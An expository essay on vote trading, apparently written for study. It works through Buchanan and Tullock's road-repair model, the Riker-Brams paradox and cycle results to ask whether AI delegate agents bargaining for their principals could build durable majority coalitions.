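# Vote trading by AI agents across cross-cutting issues

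## The question and the terms it needs

Vote trading, which Americans call logrolling, means supporting another person's position on an issue one cares less about in return for that person's support on an issue one cares more about. Legislators do it routinely. Ordinary citizens hardly ever do, because finding partners among thousands of strangers, agreeing on terms and checking that everyone kept the bargain usually takes more effort than the bargain is worth. AI agents can now negotiate for the people who instruct them, and they may greatly reduce that effort. How this would affect majority rule depends on the role of cross-cutting divisions. According to an old idea, people who disagree on one issue often agree on another, and these divisions keep any single majority from becoming permanent.

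### Two ways of dividing a hundred people

A hypothetical district of 100 voters has two questions to settle. The first is whether to spend its public works budget on a harbour, which the 60 voters on the coast want, or on irrigation, which the 40 inland want. The second is whether to cap rents, which the 60 tenants favour and the 40 property owners oppose. Region and property are *cleavages*, lasting divisions of a society into opposed groups, and how they overlap matters a good deal.

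| Group | Public works | Rent cap | Voters if the cleavages cross-cut | Voters if they reinforce | Questions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal tenants | Harbour | For | 36 | 60 | Both |
| Coastal owners | Harbour | Against | 24 | 0 | Harbour |
| Inland tenants | Irrigation | For | 24 | 0 | Rent cap |
| Inland owners | Irrigation | Against | 16 | 40 | Neither |

Cleavages are *cross-cutting* when they divide people differently, so that opponents on one issue are often allies on another. In the cross-cutting district, the harbour and the rent cap each win with 60 votes, but not from the same 60 people. No group in the table is a majority by itself. The coastal tenants win both times, but they need the coastal owners' votes for the harbour and the inland tenants' votes for the rent cap, and 48 voters win one question and lose the other. Each further question that splits the district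 60 to 40 along a new line reduces the number of people who always win, to about 22 after three questions, 8 after five, and fewer than one after ten.

*Reinforcing* cleavages divide people along the same line on every question, so the same 60 people win every vote and the same 40 lose.

The arithmetic behind the table comes from Miller's *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (1992). If shares p₁ and p₂ of the voters hold the majority position on two issues, the share holding both is p₁p₂ + r, where r measures reinforcement. Perfect cross-cutting means r = 0, which gives 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 voters in the district. Full reinforcement here means r = 0.24, which gives 60. Miller also proves that the average share of questions on which voters get their way depends only on the size of the majorities, so it is 60 per cent in both districts, although reinforcement changes how evenly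 those wins are spread among voters.

### Madison's argument

The classic case for preferring the cross-cutting district comes from James Madison's *The Federalist 10*, published in November 1787 during the debate over the new US Constitution. Madison worried about factions, which he defined as groups of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, united by a common passion or interest against the rights of others or the good of the whole. He worried less about minority factions, which the majority can vote down, than about majority factions, which can oppress people while following legal procedures.

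Madison thought the causes of faction were permanent, because free people with different opinions and unequal property will always form different interests. Only the effects of faction could therefore be controlled. Either a majority must be prevented from having the same passion or interest at the same time, or a majority that shares one must be unable to organise. He argued that a large republic helps with both. "Extend the sphere, and you take in a greater variety of parties and interests", he wrote, and a majority is then less likely to share a motive to oppress others. Where such a motive exists, the people who feel it will have more trouble discovering their own strength and acting together. Distrust also makes people who know their purpose is unjust communicate warily, especially when many of them have to agree.

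Madison never used the word "cross-cutting", and variety is not quite the same thing. A country with twenty interests can still have a permanent majority if they all line up behind the same two camps. Pluralists, political theorists who see democracy as competition among many groups, emphasise overlap among those groups. But Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, pointed out that the patterns of preference pluralists credit with stabilising democracy are essentially the ones that social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, associates with unstable results. Miller reconciles the two by arguing that today's losers keep taking part because no result is final, a reason they would lose if a coalition could make its results final.

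### The vocabulary of a deal

The 60–40 results above assume *sincere voting*, in which each person votes on each issue according to their preference on that issue alone. A coastal owner, for example, votes for the harbour and against the rent cap. Under sincere voting, the harbour and the rent cap both pass, which is the *issue-by-issue majority outcome*. This outcome does not reflect *intensity*, which is how much a voter cares about an issue, regardless of which side they are on. An owner who would mildly enjoy a harbour but be ruined by a rent cap has one vote on each.

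Most of the theory also assumes *separable preferences*, meaning that a voter's view on one issue does not depend on what happens to the others. An inland tenant who wants irrigation whatever happens to rents has separable preferences. A tenant who wants irrigation only if a rent cap stops the landlord from taking the gain does not. Such voters may have no position on a single issue considered by itself.

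Now suppose that the coastal owners care most about rents and the inland tenants care most about irrigation, so each group is losing on the issue that matters more to it. If 11 coastal owners agree to vote for irrigation and 11 inland tenants agree in return to vote against the rent cap, both results flip, 51 to 49. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, a review of the theory, call such an exchange of votes between voters *explicit* trading. *Implicit* trading combines the issues in one proposal or platform that voters must accept or reject as a whole. One example is a single motion for irrigation and no rent cap. Such a motion is a *package deal*, or bundle, whose parts all pass or all fail.

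The trade takes 22 people rather than two because no single voter in it has a *pivotal vote*, one whose change would change the result. In a committee that splits three to two, each of the three winning votes is pivotal, but no vote is pivotal in a district that splits 60 to 40. Casella and Macé explain that when two voters trade and both come out strictly ahead, each must be giving up a pivotal vote, since otherwise nothing changes. Hardly any pair can do this in a large electorate, so trading there means organising blocs.

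The swap also affects the other 78 voters. The 16 inland owners get everything they wanted without giving anything up. The 36 coastal tenants lose both of the votes they would have won. Their loss is the *cost to outsiders*, which economists call a negative externality.

A package is harder to pass than the swap, because it needs 51 people who prefer the whole of it. Against harbour plus rent cap, the motion for irrigation and no cap starts with the 16 inland owners, so it needs 35 of the 48 voters in the two mixed groups to care more about the question they are losing. Miller, following the economist Anthony Downs, calls the resulting alliance a coalition of minorities. In a district halfway to full reinforcement (48, 12, 12 and 28 voters in the table's four rows), the package would need 23 of the 24 mixed voters. A fully reinforcing district has no mixed voters, so no such package can win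 there.

The voting might settle on a *Condorcet winner*, an outcome that beats every other outcome in a pairwise majority vote. Harbour plus rent cap is a Condorcet winner if most of the mixed voters care more about the issue they already win, because it then beats each of the three alternatives. When preferences are separable, no other outcome could be a Condorcet winner, because any other outcome decides at least one issue against the majority, and a majority would vote to reverse that issue and leave the rest alone.

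If all 48 mixed voters care more about the question they are losing, the district has no Condorcet winner. Irrigation without a cap beats harbour with a cap by 64 to 36. Harbour with a cap beats harbour without one by 60 to 40, thanks to the tenants' votes. Harbour without a cap beats irrigation without a cap by 60 to 40, thanks to the coast's votes. This is a *majority cycle*, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

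The last and newest term is *delegate agent*, an AI agent that bargains or votes for one person, its *principal*. For example, an inland tenant's agent might offer the tenant's vote on rents to a coastal owner's agent in return for the owner's vote on irrigation. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where such agents deliberate. Each is a persistent agent that starts from a person's views and takes part when the person cannot. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines a personal advocate with much wider powers to negotiate.

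### The conjecture

With these terms the worry about AI agents and majority rule comes down to a chain of four steps.

1. Delegate agents find trades across many issues, including trades that their principals would never have found.
2. The trades benefit the people who are party to them.
3. The agents join the trades into one package, so that a member who wants any part of it has to support all of it.
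4. The package binds its members for a long time. They become a *durable coalition*, one whose members keep voting together although outsiders offer some of them better terms.

If all four hold, the variety of interests that Madison relied on for protection against a majority instead helps one form. In the cross-cutting district, the coastal owners and the inland tenants can trade votes because they disagree on both questions and rank them differently. Madison's other obstacle was the difficulty of discovering a majority's strength and acting in unison. That is largely a matter of search and communication, which software makes easy. The resulting majority need not share any passion or interest, because a list of bargains is enough to hold it together.

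The fourth step conflicts with the other three, though. Once the package has passed, the coastal owners are rid of the rent cap but still want their harbour, and 60 of the 100 voters would now give it to them. The differences in intensity that made the package possible also give its supporters a reason to abandon it. So the conjecture probably needs *binding commitments*, promises that their makers cannot break because a court, a rule or computer code enforces them. Without these, better bargaining agents might just as easily speed up the cycle by putting together a new majority as fast as the old one forms.

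### Who has tested it

The conjecture combines the theory of vote trading with recent experiments with agents built on large language models, two bodies of work that have had little to do with each other. The theory goes back to James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's model of farmers bargaining over road repairs in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Several experiments cover some of the conjecture's four steps. No test of all four together had been found by December 2026, but one may exist.

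Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents settle five issues at once, with four options on each. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent secretly wanted no deal. The rules combined the issues into a package, so the agents did not have to build one out of separate trades. The agents often reached agreement easily, but the terms could be bad. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, a small model, agreed in 99.5 per cent of baseline games when it ran without a reasoning step. The rate of agreements in which some party accepted less than its stated minimum was 67.8 per cent, compared with 14.7 per cent with reasoning switched on. This is a warning about the second step, because an agent that agrees to anything is hardly benefiting its principal. The same parties met repeatedly and kept trust scores on one another, but each game was a new negotiation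 and no coalition had to hold from one to the next.

In *Digital Pantheon* (2026), agents representing Flemish political parties negotiate a coalition agreement, which is a package in the full sense. The evaluation compares the text of that agreement with the one the real parties adopted after the 2019 election. This comparison doesn't show whether the simulated parties would have kept to their agreement. In *PoliticalSim* (2026), simulated interest groups promise money to legislators' campaign funds in return for votes on a single bill. This is vote buying rather than vote trading, because no second issue is involved.

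The most direct numbers on how long alliances last come from *NomicLaw* (2025), in which language models propose rules and vote on them. In groups of different models, an agent joined or left the winning bloc between consecutive rounds about 39 per cent of the time, and it returned another agent's earlier support only about 16 per cent of the time. These alliances were loose, though they formed without any package to hold them together.

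*Training AI to Govern for Us*, by Hall, Fleming and Mayhew in the newsletter Free Systems, describes the nearest thing to a test of the whole chain, a class exercise at Stanford. Each student's agent bargained in a chamber over three proposals, and code enforced every deal an agent accepted. The exercise therefore combined real principals, several issues and binding promises. But the agents mostly exchanged votes for tokens, the three proposals never became a package, and the exercise was too short to show whether a coalition would last.

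## A hundred farmers: Buchanan and Tullock's model of vote trading

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock were among the founders of public choice, which applies the tools of economics to politics. In chapter 10 of *The Calculus of Consent*, they imagine a township of 100 farmers with similar farms. State highways run through it, but the farmers can reach them only by local roads, each stretch of which serves four or five farmers. Any farmer may ask the township to repair a road. If a simple majority agrees, all 100 share the cost through the property tax.

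If the farmers vote sincerely on one road at a time, the township never repairs anything. Each repair would benefit only a handful of farmers, and the other 95 or so would vote against being taxed for it. Every farmer may dislike this result, since each might gladly help pay for all the roads to get their own repaired.

Farmers can get their own roads repaired by voting for repairs to one another's. Buchanan and Tullock thought such trading was pervasive wherever a fairly small group votes openly on a steady sequence of measures. Trading is harder in a referendum because voters don't know when the next suitable issue will come up, and the secret ballot keeps them from checking whether a partner kept a promise. Delegate agents could help voters find partners, but they couldn't check how those partners voted as long as people cast secret ballots themselves.

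### Kantians and maximizers

Farmers with enough public spirit could maintain the roads without trading votes. Buchanan and Tullock first suppose that each farmer weighs costs against benefits to decide what standard of repair all the township's roads should meet, then votes for any repair needed to meet it, whoever lives on the road. They call these farmers "Kantian", after Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. If all 100 vote this way, every road stays at the standard the median farmer prefers. Buchanan and Tullock use this as a rough benchmark for a "correct" result, but they don't claim it is efficient, because it ignores how strongly each farmer feels about repairs.

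A "maximizing" farmer votes for repairs to their own road at every opportunity and against repairs to any other road. One maximizer among 99 Kantians gets a slightly better road or a slightly lower tax bill. As more farmers switch, the remaining Kantians pay more and get less. In the extreme case, 51 maximizers live on one set of roads and 49 Kantians on another. The Kantians never get a repair, yet they pay 49 per cent of the cost of the maximizers' repairs. Buchanan and Tullock expect the Kantians to give up voting this way because it so clearly leaves them worse off.

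Buchanan and Tullock doubted that farmers would hold back, even if they foresaw where this leads. They compared expecting restraint to telling a trade union not to push up wages because other unions will do the same and prices will rise. Unions push anyway, because whoever moves first gains for a while. A farmer might be willing to hold back if all the others did, but would have to believe that each of the other 99 had the same attitude and the same belief about everyone else. Buchanan and Tullock thought so much mutual trust highly improbable.

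### Intensity as the reason to trade

Buchanan and Tullock argue that trading changes a result only when the minority on an issue feels more strongly about it than the majority. The minority must care enough to give up votes on other issues to win over the majority's least committed members. If the majority cares as much or more, it prevails with or without trading, since its intense members can make counteroffers. They give the example of a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time, which might pass a national referendum with 51 per cent of the vote, most of it from lukewarm supporters. In Congress it would have no chance, because the threatened minority's supporters would promise votes on other bills to anyone who helped defeat it.

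The farmers fit this pattern. The few who live on a road care a lot about repairing it, while each of the others cares only about paying a small tax. None of them needs to know how strongly a neighbour feels. Each compares the value of having their own road repaired with the tax they will pay for the repairs they must support in return.

A minority that feels strongly about an issue can gain from a trade that leaves the township worse off. Five farmers who each gain $60 feel more strongly than 95 who each lose $5, but the five gain only $300 in total while the 95 lose $475.

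The farmers trade votes explicitly. Buchanan and Tullock's main example of implicit trading is a party programme. A voter who cares enough about one item may support the party despite opposing all the others.

### The 49 taxpayers nobody counts

Once everyone is a maximizer, each farmer makes deals with enough others to reach 51 votes, and these majorities overlap. In Buchanan and Tullock's illustration, farmer A bargains with farmers B to M, while farmer M reaches a majority with A and farmers N to Z. Because every farmer can find a majority, the township now repairs every road to too high a standard.

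Suppose a repair costs $100 for each farmer it serves and is worth $60 to that farmer. A farmer's own deals cover repairs for 51 people, which cost $5,100, or $51 for each of the 100 taxpayers. If these were the only repairs, the farmer would gain $9. But other farmers' deals cover the remaining 49 people, so everyone pays $100 in tax and ends up $40 worse off than if the township had repaired nothing. A farmer who refused to trade would do worse still, paying $99 for other people's roads and getting no repair. The farmers in each bargain treat the taxes of the 49 people outside it as what Buchanan and Tullock call a "free gift", but each farmer also pays for bargains that exclude them.

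The problem arises wherever the benefits of public spending are more concentrated than its costs. It disappears for a service like police protection if everyone benefits and everyone pays. Buchanan and Tullock also accept that trading may produce a better outcome than the Kantian result when a minority cares intensely about good roads everywhere and the majority is nearly indifferent. They consider the case for some vote trading reasonably strong. In a review of later work, Casella and Macé find that vote trading is typically inefficient.

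In their next chapter, Buchanan and Tullock ask what would happen if the township had to put all its repairs into a single bill. A minority of farmers would then get no repairs. They argue that this matters little to someone choosing a voting rule in advance, who expects to bear some cost either way, but it matters a lot to the conjecture about AI agents. Separate bargains spread the waste over everyone, since each farmer wins some votes and loses others. Agents that combined those bargains into one package would concentrate the loss on the farmers left out, who would lose every time if the same coalition kept winning.

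### Why 51 farmers cannot stay together

Buchanan and Tullock expected the winning coalition to change. Once the 49 Kantians become maximizers, they need only two more votes for a majority. They can get them by promising two of the 51 farmers in the current coalition very good maintenance on their roads, at the expense of its other 49 members. The new majority can be broken up in the same way, so a permanent coalition of 51 formed to exploit the remaining 49 is not stable.

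Their next two chapters reduce the problem to a game in which three farmers divide a $1 road grant by majority vote. If farmers 2 and 3 agree to split it equally, the three receive (0, ½, ½). Farmer 1, who would get nothing, can then offer farmer 2 a larger share, (¼, ¾, 0). Farmer 3, now left out, can offer farmer 1 half the money, (½, 0, ½), which leaves farmer 2 with nothing. An equal three-way split is the least stable division, because any two farmers can do better by excluding the third.

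A farmer who could see two moves ahead might foresee Farmer 2's misfortune, refuse the ¾ and stay with the original partner. Buchanan and Tullock thought that such foresight gives an even split between two partners some stability, but that its influence weakens in large groups, where each member matters less. Delegate agents might restore some of that stability by calculating further ahead than people usually do, but they would also find tempting offers faster. It is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

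When the farmers have to raise the money themselves, a majority may also waste it. In *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, the book's twelfth chapter, three farmers each start with a third of a dollar, and road repairs return only five-sixths of what they cost. Two farmers can profit by taxing all three and spending the whole dollar on their two roads. The three end up with (5/12, 5/12, 0), so the first two each gain 1/12 and the third loses 4/12.

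If cash side payments were allowed, the third farmer could prevent the repairs by paying the other two ⅛ of a dollar each. That would leave (11/24, 11/24, 1/12), which all three prefer to the repairs. Cash would prevent the waste, but the majority could still exploit the third farmer by demanding the rest. Vote trading is a cruder form of payment, although Buchanan and Tullock expected it to work more like money as the range of issues widened, which is the situation the conjecture describes.

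The Paris School of Economics (2020), summarizing Casella and Macé's review, writes that Buchanan and Tullock saw vote trading as a solution to both the instability and inefficiency of majority rule. Tullock did argue elsewhere that trading removes majority cycles, but the farmer model gives that view little support.

### Three farmers and three roads

The equal split in the grant game was unstable, but dropping a farmer didn't waste any of the grant. Another example shows that a majority will also abandon a package that includes everyone even when that package produces the most value. Three farmers each have a road. Repairing one costs 6, which the township raises by taxing each farmer 2. The repair is worth 7 to the road's owner, so it gives the owner +5 and each of the others −2, a net gain of 1 for the township. On its own, every repair fails by two votes to one. A partial repair scales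 the costs and benefits in proportion.

| Package | Farmer 1 | Farmer 2 | Farmer 3 | Total | Who prefers it to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three roads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | – |
| Roads 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 | Farmers 1 and 2 |
| Road 1 in full, road 3 at 80% | 3.4 | −3.6 | 2 | 1.8 | Farmers 1 and 3 |
| Road 3 in full, road 2 at 80% | −3.6 | 2 | 3.4 | 1.8 | Farmers 2 and 3 |
| Road 2 in full, road 1 at 80% | 2 | 3.4 | −3.6 | 1.8 | Farmers 1 and 2 |

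Repairing all three roads leaves each farmer 1 better off, and no other package has a higher total gain. But farmers 1 and 2 can each save 2 in tax by dropping road 3. Together they gain 4 while farmer 3 loses 5, and their two votes are enough to pass the change. Under majority rule, they benefit from leaving out a repair that is worth more than it costs, because most of its value goes to someone whose vote they don't need.

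Farmer 3 then has a strong reason to break up the pair. If farmer 3 settles for an 80 per cent repair of road 3, farmer 1's tax bill stays lower and farmer 1 gets 3.4, more than the 3 from the deal with farmer 2. Farmer 2, left with −3.6, can make the same kind of offer to farmer 3, and farmer 1 can then make one to farmer 2. From the last row, farmers 1 and 3 would both prefer to return to the third row, so the cycle can continue for ever. The farmers are all rational and well informed, so understanding the game better would not by itself enable an agent to stop the cycle.

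The deal between farmers 1 and 2 has another weakness if the township votes on the roads one at a time. Once road 1 has passed, farmer 1 would do better to vote against road 2, which would leave payoffs of (5, −2, −2). A package deal prevents this cheating, but it doesn't stop farmer 3 from proposing a rival package.

To stop rival offers, the farmers would need a binding commitment. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical paper on when bargainers reach a single agreement that includes everyone, recommends that software agents use agreements that end only by unanimous consent, where possible. It also warns that its model leaves out mistakes and changing circumstances, which could turn an agreement that is hard to leave into a trap. In the three-farmer example, a pact that needs every signatory's consent to end would preserve (1, 1, 1) if all three farmers signed it, but it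 would also preserve (3, 3, −4) if farmers 1 and 2 signed first.

### What a higher threshold costs

Farmer 3 would not need a pact if repairs required all three votes. Anyone who stood to lose could block the package, so the township could no longer choose (3, 3, −4) over doing nothing. A threshold above a majority but short of unanimity gives partial protection. In the township of 100, where a repair costs $100 per farmer served, a deal that needs 51 votes can benefit its members if a repair is worth more than $51 to each. If the deal needed 80 votes, a repair would have to be worth more than $80, because the members would bear more of the cost themselves.

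In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the sixth chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock weigh this protection against the effort of reaching agreement. They imagine a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of future votes they will be on. If K of the N members must agree, the person expects to lose C(K) from decisions others impose and D(K) from the time and effort of bargaining. C falls as K rises and reaches zero at unanimity. D rises with K, steeply as K approaches N. The best threshold is the K that minimises C(K) + D(K). They see no general reason for this to be a bare majority.

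Buchanan and Tullock explain in chapter 8 that bargaining takes time and effort even when everyone stands to gain, because people hide how much they want a deal in order to get a larger share of the gains. Majority rule limits this because the others can replace a stubborn partner, which they can't do under unanimity. Farmer 3 could refuse to sign unless the township repaired road 3 in full and the other two at only 70 per cent. The payoffs would be (0.1, 0.1, 2.2), so everyone would still be better off than with no deal. But farmers 1 and 2 could make the same demand for their own roads, and the three might never agree.

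Experiments with people show both sides of this trade-off. In Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg's *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013), 48 participants in Oxford divided £20 in groups of three, and the sum shrank by a tenth after each failed round. Under majority rule 87 per cent of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70 per cent under unanimity. The difference was partly because unanimity needs one more yes vote, but people were also tougher under unanimity. Theory predicts that they would accept offers of about 30 per cent of the money, but they turned down 64 per cent of such offers under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule.

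Unanimity also protected each player, with almost every proposal giving everyone at least 30 per cent. Under majority rule, about half the proposals in the first of 15 periods were equal splits, but in the last ten periods more than three-quarters left one person with nothing. The players had learned to exclude one person, as farmers 1 and 2 exclude farmer 3.

### If agents make bargaining cheap

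Easier bargaining lowers D and leaves C unchanged, so in Buchanan and Tullock's framework the best threshold should rise. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, found people responding this way. They let 17 groups of five choose how many yes votes a decision would need, and charged a fee for each vote the proposer solicited. When members stood to lose most from an unwelcome decision, the average threshold they voted for rose from 2.31 when the fee was $2.00 to 3.66 when it was $0.50. No group chose unanimity, even at the lowest fee.

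A fee per vote represents the effort of finding and contacting partners well, and agents can clearly reduce that effort. It represents stubbornness and concealment less well, and Buchanan and Tullock blamed those for most of the cost near unanimity. An agent told to get the best deal for its principal has the same reasons to hold out as the principal.

Even when agents can communicate easily, they may not bring good deals to a vote. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had GPT-4.1 play three representatives, each told to maximise its own group's payoff. In each of 12 games with conflicting interests, the available plans included one that would benefit all three groups. Ali ran each game twice under majority rule and twice under unanimity. The representatives passed 15 of 24 offers under majority rule, all at some group's expense, and only two under unanimity,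 both of which benefited everyone.

Stubborn voting does not seem to have been the main cause. In 60 further games under unanimity with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the representative most at risk always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. The proposer, who controlled the ballot, usually offered something else, and only six games ended with a plan that benefited everyone. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Voters approved every offer that helped all three groups. It is encouraging that a simple count helped this much, but picking plans at random would have put a mutually beneficial one on the ballot about as often. The games also allowed only one final offer, so we cannot tell from them how long agents would hold out over repeated rounds.

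*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that bargaining would be enough even if it cost nothing. The paper considers firms that harm one another through the product market when they automate. It argues that they would still automate under free bargaining, because automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, and rivals cannot verify a promise to stop. The maximizing farmers are in much the same position. Each would like everyone to show restraint, but a farmer who does so alone only becomes poorer.

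Easier bargaining would not raise the threshold by itself, either. If a township or legislature kept simple majority rule, agents would help members find more deals that leave 49 people to pay. Members would have to agree to raise the threshold, and Buchanan and Tullock expected such agreement only among people who cannot predict which side they will be on. They say their analysis has little relevance to a society where sharp divisions by class, race or religion make lasting coalitions predictable and give one of them a clear advantage. They thought coalitions would tend to be temporary as long as people could move among groups. But if agents bound 51 farmers into a lasting coalition, those farmers would know which side they were on and would have little reason to vote for a higher threshold.

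## Three voters and six bills: when trades leave everyone worse off

In Buchanan and Tullock's township, vote trading passed repairs that cost more than they were worth. Trading can also defeat bills that were worth passing. In 1973 the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams published an example with three voters and six bills. Every trade benefits both voters who make it, yet all three end up worse off than if nobody had traded. Riker and Brams called this the paradox of vote trading.

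The numbers below, which Casella and Macé reproduce in their review, are each voter's gain or loss if a bill passes. A bill that fails is worth zero to everyone.

| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | If all six pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

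Two voters favour each bill and one opposes it, so under sincere voting all six pass and each voter gets 2. But each voter strongly dislikes two of the bills. Voter 2 mildly favours bill X and hates bill Y, while voter 3 mildly favours Y and hates X, so voter 2 trades its vote on X for voter 3's vote on Y. Voter 3 now casts two votes against X, voter 2 casts two against Y, and both bills fail by two votes to one.

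| | Bills that fail | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Voters 2 and 3 trade | X, Y | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 trade | X, Y, W, Z | −2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| Voters 1 and 3 trade | All six | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other two trades work the same way. Voter 1 gives voter 2 a vote on W in exchange for one on Z, then gives voter 3 a vote on V in exchange for one on T. In each trade, both partners give up a gain of 2 to avoid a loss of 4, so each comes out 2 ahead. The third voter liked both of the bills that the trade defeats and loses 6. Over all three trades, each voter trades twice, gaining 4, and is left out once, losing 6.

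A stricter voting rule does not necessarily prevent trades from leaving everyone worse off. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, extended the result to decisions that require unanimity.

### What happens to a voter who refuses

Voter 1 might foresee all this and refuse to trade. Voters 2 and 3 could then trade with each other a second time, exchanging votes on W and V. Those two bills would fail along with X and Y, leaving payoffs of (−8, 5, 5). Casella and Macé mention this alternative in a footnote, and it is directly relevant to the conjecture about lasting coalitions. Everyone ends up worse off when every pair trades, but if the same two voters trade only with each other, they do better than they did without trading and the third does worse.

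The alliance is also *stable*, which in this literature means that no group of voters can make a further trade that benefits all its members. Voter 1 badly wants Z and T to fail, and either ally could arrange that, but voter 1 has nothing to offer in return. Voter 2 would like X and V to pass, but voter 3 now holds two of the three votes on each. Voter 2 likewise holds two of the three votes on Y and W, which voter 3 would like to pass.

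This protection depends on the allies having handed over their votes. If they had only promised them, voter 1 could propose passing X, T and V and dropping the rest. That would give voter 1 a payoff of 1 and voter 2 a payoff of 8, and together they are a majority. The alliance would then be as easy to break as the farmers' coalition of 51.

### Why both partners must give up a pivotal vote

According to a rule from Riker and Brams, both partners in a profitable trade must give up a pivotal vote. Suppose two voters exchange votes on several bills. If they agree about a bill, exchanging votes on it changes nothing, because either of them would cast those votes the same way. If they disagree, any change in the result helps one and hurts the other. So for both to gain, at least two results must change, one in each partner's favour. On each of those bills, the partner who loses must have given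 away the vote that decided it.

Buchanan and Tullock explained trading by differences in how strongly voters care about each issue. Trading requires those differences, but the traded votes must also be able to change an outcome. If four members of a five-person committee favour a bill, the one opponent gains nothing by acquiring a second vote, because the bill still passes by three votes to two. A delegate agent looking for trades therefore needs to know how close each vote will be as well as what everyone cares about. It also has to check again after each trade, because the trade changes who holds the deciding votes.

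### Why a winning package always belongs to a cycle

Tullock hoped that trading would cure the main weakness of majority rule. Casella and Macé find two claims in his articles of 1959 and 1961 and his appendix to *The Calculus of Consent*: trading will reach a Condorcet winner if one exists, and it will prevent majority cycles if none does. Tullock wrote that where trading is normal, "the problem of the cyclical majority vanishes".

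The first claim conflicts with the rule that, with separable preferences, only the issue-by-issue majority outcome can be a Condorcet winner. Park's 1967 work implied this rule, and Kadane derived it independently in 1972. Voters already get the majority outcome by voting sincerely, so trading can't help them find a Condorcet winner. At most, it can keep them at that outcome or return them to it.

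The second claim has a related problem. Suppose that a majority prefers some package P to M, the issue-by-issue majority outcome.

1. P must differ from M on at least two issues. If it differed on only one, a majority would prefer M.
2. Take one of these issues and switch it to the majority's position, leaving the rest of P alone. A majority prefers the result, because preferences are separable.
3. Do the same with each remaining issue. A majority supports every switch, though not necessarily the same majority each time.
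4. The last switch leads back to M. Since a majority prefers P to M, the cycle is complete.

In the three-voter example, M is the outcome in which all six bills pass. Voters 2 and 3 prefer the package that drops X and Y, which changes the payoffs from (2, 2, 2) to (−4, 4, 4). Voters 1 and 2 would then vote to restore X, giving (−1, 6, 0). Voters 1 and 3 would then vote to restore Y, returning the payoffs to (2, 2, 2).

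Miller (1992) proves in general that majorities can get from any other outcome to M by changing one issue at a time. He credits earlier versions of the proof to Kadane and to his own papers of 1975 and 1977. Casella and Macé also list Bernholz and Schwartz among the writers of the 1970s who linked the stability of trading to the existence of a Condorcet winner. Koehler even argued, in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (1975), that the conditions for vote trading and for majority cycles are logically equivalent.

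The link holds for three voters because any two who trade are already a majority. In a larger committee, two people can benefit from a trade that most members dislike, so a trade can take place even when a Condorcet winner exists. Koehler's equivalence therefore doesn't extend to every exchange of votes. The four-step proof applies to any package that a majority prefers to M, which is the kind the conjecture requires. However cleverly agents assemble such a package, majorities would support undoing it one piece at a time. It can last only if something prevents those votes, such as a binding commitment or the kind of institution discussed in the section on the US farm bill.

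More issues probably mean more such packages. Miller points out that a package covering every issue becomes harder to pass as the list grows, because most voters already win on most issues and won't give up those wins to gain a few others. But a longer list also contains more combinations of two or three issues, so at least one of them is more likely to attract a majority. Agents that can search all the combinations would find these packages more often than people do, and each package would come with its own cycle.

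### Does the trading ever stop?

A majority cycle is a pattern in people's preferences, so its existence doesn't mean that people who trade votes will keep trading forever. Riker and Brams thought trading would settle down only if voters traded in pairs. The political scientist John Ferejohn, who also doubted that trading in larger groups would settle down, wrote in 1974 that "we really know very little theoretically about vote trading". Work on the theory then nearly stopped for decades.

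*Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2018) returns to the question, treating votes as physical ballots, each usable on only one bill. A trade gives ballots permanently to their new owner, who may trade them again. Any group can trade as long as every member would gain if the vote took place immediately afterwards.

Their main idea is to give each voter a score. Each bill adds to the score the number of ballots the voter holds on it times its importance to that voter. In Riker and Brams's example, every trader swaps a ballot on a bill of importance 2 for a ballot on one of importance 4, so the trader's score rises by 2. Scores can't rise indefinitely because the number of ballots is fixed, so the trading has to end.

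Some of the more complicated trades lower a trader's score. Even so, Casella and Palfrey prove that from any starting point, with any number of voters and bills, at least one sequence of trades ends in a stable allocation of votes. If every available trade has some chance of being the next one, the voters are certain to reach one eventually.

If any group may trade, a stable allocation also produces a *Pareto-optimal* outcome, meaning that no other outcome would make some voters better off without making others worse off. If another outcome were better for everyone, all the voters could trade to reach it. The outcome with payoffs of (0, 0, 0) is stable only if voters must trade in pairs, since all three could otherwise agree to return every vote and restore (2, 2, 2). Voters 2 and 3 could then begin the same sequence of trades again. Pareto optimality is also a weak standard. The outcome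 of the alliance that leaves voter 1 with −8 is Pareto-optimal, because any other outcome would make voter 2 or voter 3 worse off.

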